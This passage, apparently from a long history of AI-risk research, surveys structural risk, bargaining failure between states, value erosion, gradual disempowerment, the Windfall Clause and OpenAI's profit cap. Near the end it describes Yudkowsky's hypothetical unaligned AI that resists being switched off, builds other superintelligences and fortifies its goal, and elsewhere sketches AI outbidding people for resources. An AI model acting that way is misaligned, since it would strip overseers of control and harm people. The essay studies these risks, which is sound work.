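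The choice of label affected which problems researchers treated as urgent. Dai complained that the narrow definition moved problems he considered crucial into "competence", as if they could wait. Christiano agreed that a definition should not settle priorities, and regretted having called those problems less urgent when he explained his definition. Dai also feared that people who use "alignment" in its broad sense might hear that researchers are optimistic about it and conclude that those researchers are equally optimistic about the moral questions.

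## 2019–2020: war and competition among actors whose AI works as intended

By 2019, most people who wrote about the risks of AI sorted them into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for *Lawfare*, argued that this leaves out harm that happens when every system works and nobody means harm. They wanted analysts to study how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and they called the resulting dangers structural. Stopping or deterring a criminal can prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but changing any one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

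One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one well-known account, Europe's railways helped to cause the war because interlocking timetables forced each state to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Even a government that only wanted to defend itself could not risk waiting. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, and the example is meant only to illustrate how a technology that works as intended can make war more likely.

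Zwetsloot and Dafoe used nuclear deterrence to show how AI that works as intended could make war more likely. A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one, so some of its missiles and submarines have to survive. AI that sifts through sensor data might find them. A state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it never wanted a war. The AI that tracks the submarines is already doing what the navy asked, so making it follow instructions better would not remove the danger, and the war itself need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. They saw a similar danger in computer networks. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each state has more reason to break into its rivals' systems before a crisis begins.

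The third example is weaker because it doesn't show that any danger would remain once every deployed system was aligned. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Like a careless team in the 2013 race model, Uber left a known precaution unused.

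Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no authority can do so between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If every government takes that position, suspecting that its adversaries are turning to such weapons is enough to lead each one to do the same.

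### Why states with obedient AI might still fight

War is wasteful, so there is normally some way of dividing the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. If two governments have competent and loyal AI advisers, it is not obvious why they wouldn't find such a division. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took up this problem in a research agenda published in January 2020, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton borrowed the answers from the political scientist James Fearon, who had argued in 1995 that rational leaders go to war mainly because they hide information about their strength, can't make binding promises, or can't divide what they are fighting over.

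Hidden information can lead two states to war. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each 10. B believes that each side would win half the time, so war is worth 40 to B, and it will give up at most 60 to avoid one. But A has secretly found a way into B's air defences and knows that it would win 80% of the time. War is therefore worth 70 to A, and it won't accept 60. A could tell B that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak state would make the same claim. It could prove the claim by revealing the flaw, but B would then repair it. Because A's AI is loyal, it keeps the secret, and the two states fight.

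The problem of promises is harder, because it arises even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B will divide a prize of 100 next year, and a war would again cost each of them 10. If they fight now, A has a 50% chance of winning the whole prize, but B's AI is improving fast, and by next year A's chance will be only 20%. Fighting now is worth 40 to A. If A waits, war will be worth 70 to B, so B will refuse any deal that gives it less than 70. That would leave A with at most 30, so A attacks now.

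War leaves both states worse off than a deal would. War now is worth only 40 to each, so B would gladly promise A 45 next year and keep 55. But next year B will have no reason to keep that promise, and A knows it. This can happen even if both AI systems calculate correctly, explain their calculations honestly and follow every order. Better advice wouldn't prevent the war, because A's leaders have made no mistake.

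A is bound to attack if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the combined cost of the war as a share of the prize. In this example, that is 20 percentage points. If A's chance were going to fall only to 35%, B would insist on at least 55 next year, leaving up to 45 for A, and a deal would be possible. A sudden shift in power may therefore rule out a peaceful settlement that a slower shift would allow. B could prevent the war by slowing its own AI programme, provided that A could check that B had done so.

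Fearon's remaining explanation, that some stakes can't be divided, matters less. Clifton repeats a suggestion that two states in a territorial dispute could agree on a simulator that predicts who would win a war, then settle the dispute by a draw weighted by its prediction. Advanced AI may be able to provide such a simulator. Each state would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, without fighting. But the loser could still go to war, so the agreement works only if both states can commit in advance to accept the result.

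The argument has two limits. It assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits, and Clifton doubted that AI systems, or the people using them, would always do so. It also describes conflict in general, and states fought over shifts in power long before computers. AI adds to the danger if it makes power shift faster or increases the losses when bargaining fails, and Clifton thought those losses might grow massively as the actors become more capable. He was most interested in powerful AI agents, but he noted that bargaining could also fail in the same ways among people using narrow AI tools.

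### Promises that machines could keep

AI might also make promises easier to keep. Clifton's agenda describes an idea from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two states would both gain from disarming, but each would gain more by cheating. Each submits a program that disarms if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise arms. Neither state can gain by submitting a different program, because the other state's program would then arm. If B could hand its side of the bargain to such a program, A would have no reason to attack. But A would still have to be sure that the code it read controlled B's army, and Clifton listed this among the unsolved problems.

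The ability to make binding commitments has a drawback, because it works for threats as well as promises. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Clifton feared that AI systems or their overseers would rush to commit to threats before their rivals did. Watching a rival closely might reveal a doomsday device before it was finished, but it also makes commitment more attractive, because a commitment sways only a rival who can see it. In a later agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk also expected commitments to help AI systems cooperate in some negotiations and to lock in incompatible demands in others.

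Clifton also discussed a proposal by Tobias Baumann, co-author of the article on malevolent leaders, for making threats harmless. Suppose a government's AI negotiator acts as if it cared deeply about a worthless object, such as a statue, and a blackmailer finds the statue slightly easier to threaten than the country's citizens. The blackmailer would threaten the statue, and if the negotiation failed, the country would lose only the statue. The government would have to convince the blackmailer that its negotiator really would give in to save the statue.

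Much of this research is technical, but it isn't alignment research in Christiano's sense. A perfectly obedient AI negotiator could still be unable to prove that it will keep its word. Clifton also warned that the research could backfire by making threats more credible. He tentatively thought that a world with one dominant actor would have less conflict, but such a world would be more exposed to the permanent tyranny that Dafoe feared.

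### Giving things up to keep up

Competition can also do damage without fighting. Dafoe included value erosion among his four sources of catastrophe in 2018, and in 2020 he presented it as a general form of the race to cut corners on safety. If competitors can gain an advantage by giving up some safety, they can also gain one by giving up other things people care about, such as privacy or relative equality. He thought competition might eventually favour countries, companies or AI systems that had given up nearly everything except what helps them compete, and that the result could be permanent.

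Suppose two insurance companies use equally good and obedient AI. One requires a person to read every refused claim and lets that person overturn the refusal. The other doesn't, so it charges a little less and decides in seconds. Customers move to the second company until the first drops its rule or closes. This can happen even if no manager dislikes human review and the AI does what each company asks.

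A reader of Dafoe's 2020 article objected that competition doesn't generally work like this. Parents pay extra for safe baby products, and car makers advertise their crash tests. Privacy, the reader thought, had suffered mostly because governments spied on people and customers gave their data away for cheaper services. The reader saw the problem as harm to third parties, who have no say in the purchase. Dafoe answered that he meant the part of safety that buyers don't reward. He added that racing harms rival competitors even if it harms nobody else, because whatever improves one competitor's chance of winning reduces another's.

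He compared it to an auction in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. With two bidders and a prize worth 100 to each, game theory predicts that each will bid 50 on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Money spent this way goes to someone else, but when competitors bid by working every evening or abandoning human review, what they give up is lost.

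The reader's point still narrows the argument about value erosion to things that customers, voters and employers don't reward, or reward less than speed and price. People can protect some of these by law, as they did by limiting working hours, but only where the law applies. A country that worries about its neighbours' growth or armies may be unwilling to pass such a law alone.

### Many people and many AI systems

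Alignment researchers have usually imagined one person giving instructions to one AI. Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila expected this picture to become outdated almost as soon as it became accurate. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they sorted research by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out, and found that most existing work on catastrophic risk dealt with one person and one system.

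They expected four pressures to lead from one person using one AI to many people using many AIs. Outsiders would want a share of control over a powerful system. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never expected to succeed. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories would see what the system could do and build their own. Solving alignment for one user would therefore lead quickly to a world in which many aligned systems serve people who disagree.

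Critch and Krueger described this as a reason to prepare and didn't claim to know whether people would cope. Optimists could point to the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, or to the engineers who run the internet's standards without a formal hierarchy. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and share prices plunged, gives some reason for pessimism. Critch and Krueger also asked readers to imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science might leap forward, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also speed up.

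Neither set of examples settles much. Fourteen years is a long time in AI, and most share prices recovered on the afternoon of the flash crash, whereas a war started by interacting weapons systems would not be undone so quickly. Critch and Krueger's advice, which doesn't depend on the answer, was to solve the technical problems that arise with many people and many AI systems before the world became unstable enough to need the solutions.

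Another of their scenarios describes how an unsafe system might come about. One group runs a powerful AI that manages machine-learning projects but lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. Each group might have judged its own work safe, and neither would have tried to align the combination. This couldn't happen if alignment were truly solved in practice, so solving it in practice would take more than each group applying a method to its own system.

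### Can people copy a winning strategy?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019), Christiano had given a reason to be less afraid of competition. He imagined a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. He assumed that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with the same resources could do too. For example, if the AI starts a company to make money, an aligned AI can also start one and pay the profits to its owner. If people form 99 such groups, each can expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people keep 99%.

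The people in this story gain what Christiano called flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use. That answers part of the worry about value erosion. The owners of the insurance company that dropped human review could save the profits, wait until they were rich enough not to care about competitors, and then bring the human reviewers back. Competition would have made them postpone what they value without giving it up for good. However, some things can't be postponed. Customers whose claims a machine wrongly refused would already have lost their chance to appeal, and after thirty years nobody may remember how to judge an appeal.

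Alignment is what makes copying possible. If people could build clever AI but not aligned AI, then "build a very clever AI" would be a good strategy for something that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a useless one for everybody else. Christiano thought this was the most important way in which his assumption could fail, and it was one reason he worked on alignment. He concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but was close enough to use as a starting point. His list of ways it could fail has eleven entries, and several of them would survive a solution to alignment:

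- **Fragile people.** An AI that doesn't need food or clean air can threaten to release a plague, and an AI that serves living people has to protect them.
- **Persuasion.** As Dai had warned, a rival can change what an AI's user wants, and simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated values.
- **Threats.** A group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy it unless it gets half. The majority can't gain anything by copying this.
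- **Recklessness.** Actors who don't mind a small chance of destroying the world can use risky methods that careful people must avoid.
- **Coordination.** AI systems with explicit goals may find it easier to merge those goals and act together than people do.
- **Spending on the present.** If the AI puts everything into future influence and people put in only a tenth, its share could rise from 1% to about 10%.
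- **Institutions.** Some organisations may be easier to make effective than others, such as those that pursue short-term targets, and their aims could win out over those of their members.

The other entries concern changes in values from one generation to the next, which worried him much less, and the odd possibility that our civilisation is a simulation. He had no firm view on how serious the threats were, but could imagine them mattering a great deal. He also noted that a majority can stop a minority's bad behaviour instead of copying it.

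Wei Dai, who had suggested the entries on persuasion and coordination, objected in the comments that an aligned AI would inherit its user's mistakes. If a woman's AI respects her short-sighted choices, it will lose ground to an AI that has no user and plans perfectly, and it can't carry out a subtle strategy for her if she wouldn't approve of it. Christiano answered that she would tell her AI to gain resources she could use later and to keep her in control of them, not to start a car company. He shared the worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and agreed that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

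The assumption does less to answer Clifton, because copying protects people's share of the world but war reduces the amount there is to share. In the two-state example, A and B are evenly matched today and either can copy whatever the other does. They still fight, and each ends up with an expected 40 instead of the 50 it could have had by agreement. Christiano also mentioned the possibility of destructive conflict when he discussed threats.

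### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger later joined five other researchers in making a fuller case that individually aligned systems could add up to a bad result, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They thought economies and governments serve people as well as they do now partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies and governments need people to run them.

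In their example, customers can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and can pay for it because they work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, wages would disappear and the economy would have much less reason to produce what people want. Governments would change in a similar way. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to pay less attention to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might too. Its police and army might no longer be able to refuse orders, as in Dafoe's account of tyranny.

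Nobody has to plan any of this. Firms that insist on human managers and countries that insist on human officials fall behind competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expected remedies in one area to cause problems in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but the state gains new power over them, and they lose the influence they had over it as taxpayers. If the state also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they can read.

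Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose influence, and more and more of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The researchers considered both disasters, because people would permanently lose the ability to steer their own future. They wrote that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and that this gradual loss of influence could happen even if every AI follows its instructions.

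This argument challenges the starting point of the strategy-stealing assumption, in which Christiano's 99 groups begin with 99% of the resources. Most people have few assets and live by working, so if their labour loses its value, they have little with which to copy anyone. The argument also gives more weight to his entry on institutions. In 2019 he judged institutions to be considerably weaker than people in the relevant sense and expected that to continue for some time. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people because they needed people, so an AI's loyalty to a company or a ministry does not make it loyal to the people it affects.

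### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, guesses that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better and give them more effective control over what happens. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear.

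The reply about handing over decisions depends on what "aligned" means. A court run by AI that pursues what is good for people in general might well be an improvement, but one run by AI that does what the justice ministry wants is only as good as the ministry. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the second kind of court, so the critic's point doesn't refute it, although it does show that loss of human control isn't always harmful.

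The last reply is harder to dismiss. Shareholders could own the AI companies, voters could tax them, and people with loyal AI advisers could ask which laws would leave them powerless in twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the companies gaining from automation would use their growing wealth to influence those laws. Nobody has measured how strong the pressures described by either side are. The paper suggests measuring, among other things, the share of the economy that goes to AI as distinct from labour and capital, and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes. If labour's share stayed near 60% while AI took over much of the work, that would be strong evidence against the paper's argument.

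The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considered the problem serious even in worlds that had avoided every faster disaster, and all the options he knew of for solving it seemed horrible to him.

A more recent objection comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, societies slide towards catastrophe without anyone organising against it, which is not how people have usually treated disruptive technology. Jedlička expected movements, counter-movements and sudden reversals. He also pointed out that people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who wrongly think a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise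 cause upheaval before the AI exists.

His argument makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but resistance could still fail. By autumn 2026 people had plainly noticed the danger, yet President Trump still rejected a slowdown, citing competition between states. The conflicts Jedlička describes could also become violent, and a state that expected its rivals to emerge from the upheaval stronger would be in A's position.

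## January 2020: who receives the gains

Gradual disempowerment begins with people losing their wages. Five years before Kulveit and colleagues described it, six researchers at Dafoe's centre in Oxford, including Dafoe, proposed a way to share the money that AI would earn instead. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) asked AI companies to promise to give away part of any enormous profits they might one day make. The problem they wanted to solve could arise even if a company's AI did exactly what its owners wanted, since it could still make them extraordinarily rich and leave most other people without work.

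### How obedient AI can lower wages

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), described two ways a new technology increases inequality. Its inventors may earn far more than the invention cost them, and it may change what other people's work and property are worth.

To study the effect on wages, they assumed machines that are perfect substitutes for human workers. Suppose an economy produces 300 a year, of which workers receive 200 and the owners of factories 100. Machines then arrive that do seven times as much work as all the people together, while the number of factories stays the same. If work of both kinds still earns two-thirds of output, a standard textbook formula gives these results, ignoring the cost of the machines:

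| Income of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200 | 100 |
| Factory owners | 100 | 400 |
| Machine owners | 0 | 700 |
| Everyone | 300 | 1,200 |

The economy is four times as large, but workers have half as much as before. Eight times as much labour now competes to use the same factories, so each hour of it earns less.

Wages would fall only in the short run, because companies would respond by building more factories, which would push wages up again. Korinek and Stiglitz expected growth eventually to be limited by something that nobody can make more of, such as land, whose owners would then collect the gains. They found this encouraging because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so a government could tax those gains and share them out without slowing the economy.

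Compensation also looks affordable in the short run. If the government took 100 of the owners' 1,100 and gave it to the workers, the workers would be as well off as before and the owners would still have ten times their old income. But redistribution has its own costs, and if they are too high, workers may end up worse off no matter what the government does. Korinek and Stiglitz thought it would then be rational for workers to oppose the technology.

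They also argued that compensating workers does not interfere with free markets. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, they would insure themselves against an invention that destroyed their wages, and the contract would require the winners to pay the losers. Nobody sells such insurance because an insurer can't easily describe an invention that doesn't exist yet, and once people can imagine it, the risk is already high enough to make the premium expensive.

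Solving alignment would probably increase the downward pressure on wages. A company has to pay people to check the work of an AI that sometimes pursues the wrong goal, and it would need fewer of them if the AI reliably tried to do what the company wanted.

### Why a few companies may collect the profits

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe expected the leading AI companies to keep the gains from AI. Customers would benefit from lower prices if many companies offered equally good AI, but another copy of a digital product costs almost nothing to make, so the best product can serve nearly the whole market. He pointed to Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping, and he thought the growth of such "superstar" firms plausibly explained part of the fall in labour's share of income. AI greatly increases the range of products that work this way. Countries might also cut taxes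 to attract these companies, which would make the gains harder to share.

O'Keefe and colleagues added a reason specific to machine learning. If a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company gains by combining many kinds of data and many businesses. They did not consider this certain. If skills prove hard to transfer, each industry might have its own monopoly instead. And if AI comes to need less data, large companies lose some of their advantage.

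Many poor countries have tried to grow rich by making goods with cheap labour, which would no longer work if machines became cheaper than their workers. Because a government can tax only what is within its jurisdiction, a country without its own AI company might lose its export industries and have no windfall to tax.

### The promise

The Windfall Clause is a binding contract that a company signs before it has any serious prospect of earning a windfall. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe, the clause's lead author, put the threshold at 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. He and his colleagues knew of no company in history that had earned so much. They measured pre-tax profits against world output instead of in dollars because a sum that looks like a windfall today may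 look modest in a much larger economy.

They offered the following scale as an illustration, not a firm proposal:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit within the band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate on the scale applies only to the profit inside its band. Suppose world output is $100 trillion. A company that earns $500 billion gives nothing from the first $100 billion and 1% of the other $400 billion, for a total of $4 billion, or less than 1% of its profit. A company that earns $2 trillion gives 1% of the $900 billion in the second band and 20% of the $1 trillion in the third, for a total of $209 billion, or a little over 10% of its profit.

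The small payments in the second band are meant to get the company used to paying, give the recipients practice in spending the money, and make it harder for the company to claim later that it was never serious about the promise. Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, so a company never ends up poorer by earning more.

The Windfall Clause resembles the missing insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz described. Companies sign before anyone knows which of them, if any, will earn windfall profits, so the promise costs each of them little. A worker who lost her job to AI could receive a kind of "unemployability insurance", perhaps as money for retraining or pay for community service.

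O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the distributors to use the money effectively, answer for their decisions and give the public some voice, perhaps through elections. They left open much about how the money should be spent, including whether every country or every person should receive the same amount, or whether the poorest should come first. This raises Gabriel's question again of which principles people with different moral beliefs could accept.

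### Could a company legally sign it?

Directors of American companies must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest companies. Courts there seldom overrule directors' business decisions, and they allow donations because goodwill can benefit a company. But they expect a gift to be reasonable, and use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one case on this point, the judges approved a gift to a museum that the parties variously valued at 7% to 17% of the company's income.

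A payment of $209 billion out of $2 trillion would slightly exceed the 10% guideline. The researchers answered that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed it. They compared the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that he later turned into more than $5.3 billion, although the whole company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year. The award was reasonable at the time because nobody knew what Facebook would become, even though it looks absurd in hindsight.

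"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost by imagining a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. The company would owe about $488 billion a year. Adjusting this for the chance that it would never happen, and discounting it by 10% for every year of delay, gives $649 million in today's terms. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in cash in 2015.

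This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The more usual method, dividing each payment by 1.1 for every year of delay, gives about $1.1 billion. The date of signing matters far more. If the company expected a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the promise's expected cost would be about $207 billion, and no court has approved a donation anywhere near that size. So the legal argument works only for a company that regards a windfall as remote. The researchers called their project time-sensitive because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would also have less reason to sign.

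### Why would a company sign, and would it pay?

A company might sign the Windfall Clause to win over customers, governments and staff. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A government might also hesitate to seize a company that had promised to share its profits with the world. O'Keefe and colleagues found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where a mining company had made a fortune selling uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

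Once trillions of dollars are at stake, a company has strong reasons to look for a way out of the clause. The report considers three ways it might try. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should cover the whole corporate group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but the clause would create a debt, and the law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts. It might sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale would make sense for shareholders only if the buyer paid at least what the AI was worth to the seller. That price would count as profit, so the clause would apply to it.

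A less conspicuous way to avoid paying is to make no profit. A company that spends all its income on research, computing power and expansion may owe nothing while it grows more powerful. To remove the incentive to hold profits down, "The Windfall Clause" suggests basing payments on a company's market value, which it can't easily reduce without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then have to pay in years when it made no profit.

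The clause could also hurt the companies that sign it. Investors would prefer a rival that keeps all its profits, so the more public-spirited company might lose the race. The best answer in the report is to pay in shares instead of cash, and to let the company sell new investors shares with first claim on its profits. The report concedes that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created bad incentives.

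*The Windfall Clause* is less convincing on innovation. It argues that even the top rate leaves the company half of any extra profit, but corporate tax also comes out of that profit. Suppose a project would return 12% a year before tax. A 25% corporate tax leaves 9%. If the clause takes another 20% of the same pre-tax profit, the company keeps 6.6%, and in the top band, where the clause takes 50%, it keeps 3%. Some projects that would benefit customers would no longer be worth doing. The paper's better argument is that companies don't bear all the harm their inventions do, so a somewhat slower pace might be acceptable.

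The most common objection was that governments should simply tax the windfall. The researchers agreed that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to avoid. But a clause needs only the consent of a few companies, while a tax needs a political majority, and governments spend most of their revenue on their own citizens. The shorter conference version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested releasing a company from some of its promise if the clause and taxes together became too heavy a burden. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way for distributing profits, and argues that they should also be shared because generative AI earns money from centuries of human writing and art, whose makers mostly receive nothing.

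### Whom would it reach today?

In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to enter the second band. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so the second band now begins at about $117 billion of annual profit and the third at about $1.2 trillion.

Apple earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, and would have owed about $160 million. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI companies use, has also passed the first threshold. A chip company earning $250 billion a year would owe about $1.3 billion, or 0.5% of its profit. No company is close to the 20% rate. The Future of Life Institute, describing a later proposal, wrote that even the most profitable company was several hundred billion dollars short of it.

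The clause would not yet require payments from the companies it was written for. OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue of far less than $117 billion in 2025, so neither could have owed anything even if it had no costs. The small sums due would come from established companies that sell chips, phones, software or advertising.

This is partly by design, since O'Keefe and colleagues intended the clause for a narrow set of unlikely futures and wanted other policies for the rest. But the amount owed also depends on how many companies share the profits. Suppose AI profits reach 9% of world output. One company earning all of them would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies earning 0.9% each would owe 0.08% in total, a twentieth as much, although the workers they replaced would be no better off. To cover an oligopoly, the clause would need lower thresholds or have to count the industry's profits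 together.

No leading AI developer appears to have signed the clause. The Future of Life Institute has been researching a Windfall Trust, a fund that could start with a small part of AI's profits and in which every person born on Earth would own a share. Governments have built large funds before. Norway's invests the country's oil revenue for present and future citizens, and it already held more than $1 trillion when the Oxford report appeared. But Norway owned the oil, and there is no agreement that the world owns a share of AI.

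### OpenAI's profit cap

One company did adopt something similar. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

O'Keefe and colleagues described the cap as a possible variant of their clause. The cap addresses individual fortunes more directly because it limits what each investor gets. Shareholders who reach it can receive nothing more, however well the company does.

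OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider its public purpose as well as its profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and would receive more if their price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Altman had said in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong AGI companies.

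Whether the public gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. As an invented example, assume the caps on all investors totaled $1 trillion, leaving aside the extra shares the nonprofit may receive. If the company pays out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap and gets $260 billion with its 26% stake. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap and gets $2.6 trillion with its stake. The nonprofit receives the same amount either way if the payout is about $1.35 trillion. It does better with the stake below that level, and much worse in the extreme cases that the cap, like the Windfall Clause, was meant for.

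OpenAI kept its cap on investor returns for about six years and dropped it before any investor is known to have reached it. The cap was part of the company's own structure, which its leaders could renegotiate with investors and regulators. The Oxford researchers wanted a contract with outside distributors who could sue, which would be harder to abandon.

### When does unfairness become a catastrophe?

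Solving alignment as a method or in practice would clearly leave the problem of unequal gains unsolved. In the economy whose output rises from 300 to 1,200, every machine does what its owner wants, and the workers still lose half their income. If alignment were solved for humanity, powerful AI would presumably not leave most people poor, although people could still disagree about how much inequality is fair.

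That example describes an injustice, but the owners could repair it with one-eleventh of their income. It would become a catastrophe only if something stopped them, or anyone else, from doing so. Korinek and Stiglitz, like Kulveit and colleagues after them, thought that rich innovators might use their money to resist taxes. They might also promise to support workers once they were rich enough, then keep postponing it. During the Industrial Revolution, employers eventually had a reason to support public education because they needed skilled workers, but owners of sufficiently capable machines would not have that reason.

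Poverty would also have to become severe. At the end of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz imagined something close to the worse outcome that Kulveit and colleagues later described, with superintelligent AI outbidding people for land and energy. People then have too few children to replace themselves, and humanity shrinks without anyone attacking it. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested forbidding people to sell their share of these resources, which would create a kind of human reservation. But in this scenario AI lives for itself and people no longer own it, so it is closer to a failure of alignment than to a problem that alignment would leave unsolved. If AI were obedient, its owners would have to be the ones outbidding other people. That requires the further assumption that they would want vast amounts of land and power for their machines, which they might.

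The harm would then have to last. A generation of hardship followed by better wages would be terrible, but people could recover from it. The hardship might become permanent if the owners' wealth gave them lasting political control, or if they built AI that served one company's shareholders for ever. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a stable monopoly could give a few shareholders disproportionate political influence for a long time.

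Unrest could also lead to disaster, such as an authoritarian government, though in another country the same anger might lead to a remedy, such as a windfall tax. Dafoe cited research in 17 European countries which found that people whose jobs were easier to automate wanted more redistribution. Other studies linked exposure to automation with more support for the radical right in Europe and for Donald Trump in 2016.

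The clause would do more about poverty than about control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that it distributes profits but leaves the AI in private hands, and the stock they suggested giving to the public would carry no votes. People living on these payments might be comfortable, but they would depend on the company to keep its word. The paper warned that a company rich enough to owe a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten the judges and lawmakers who could make it pay. One protection it suggested was letting the public's lawyers use any AI that would help the company in court.

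## 2018–2021: the case that alignment was most of the problem

The arguments about misuse, tyranny, war and unshared profits mostly assume that somebody has already learned to build AI that tries to do what its operator wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that such arguments skip the hard part. He explained why to the writer Sam Harris in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript published the same month as the paper by Brundage and colleagues on malicious use. When Harris remarked that most people think the real danger is malicious use of AI that is itself safe, Yudkowsky answered that they were looking in the wrong direction and "ignoring the thing that's actually going to kill them".

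### Nobody owns an unaligned AI

Yudkowsky illustrated his view with the task of making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, which raises no moral questions. An AI would have to invent new biotechnology to do this. If it cared only about the strawberries, it might also build other superintelligences to help, prevent people from switching it off, or surround the plate with fortresses to make success slightly more certain. Yudkowsky thought that getting the strawberries onto a plate without destroying everything else was 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%, and that deciding what a powerful AI should do for humanity was part of the remainder.

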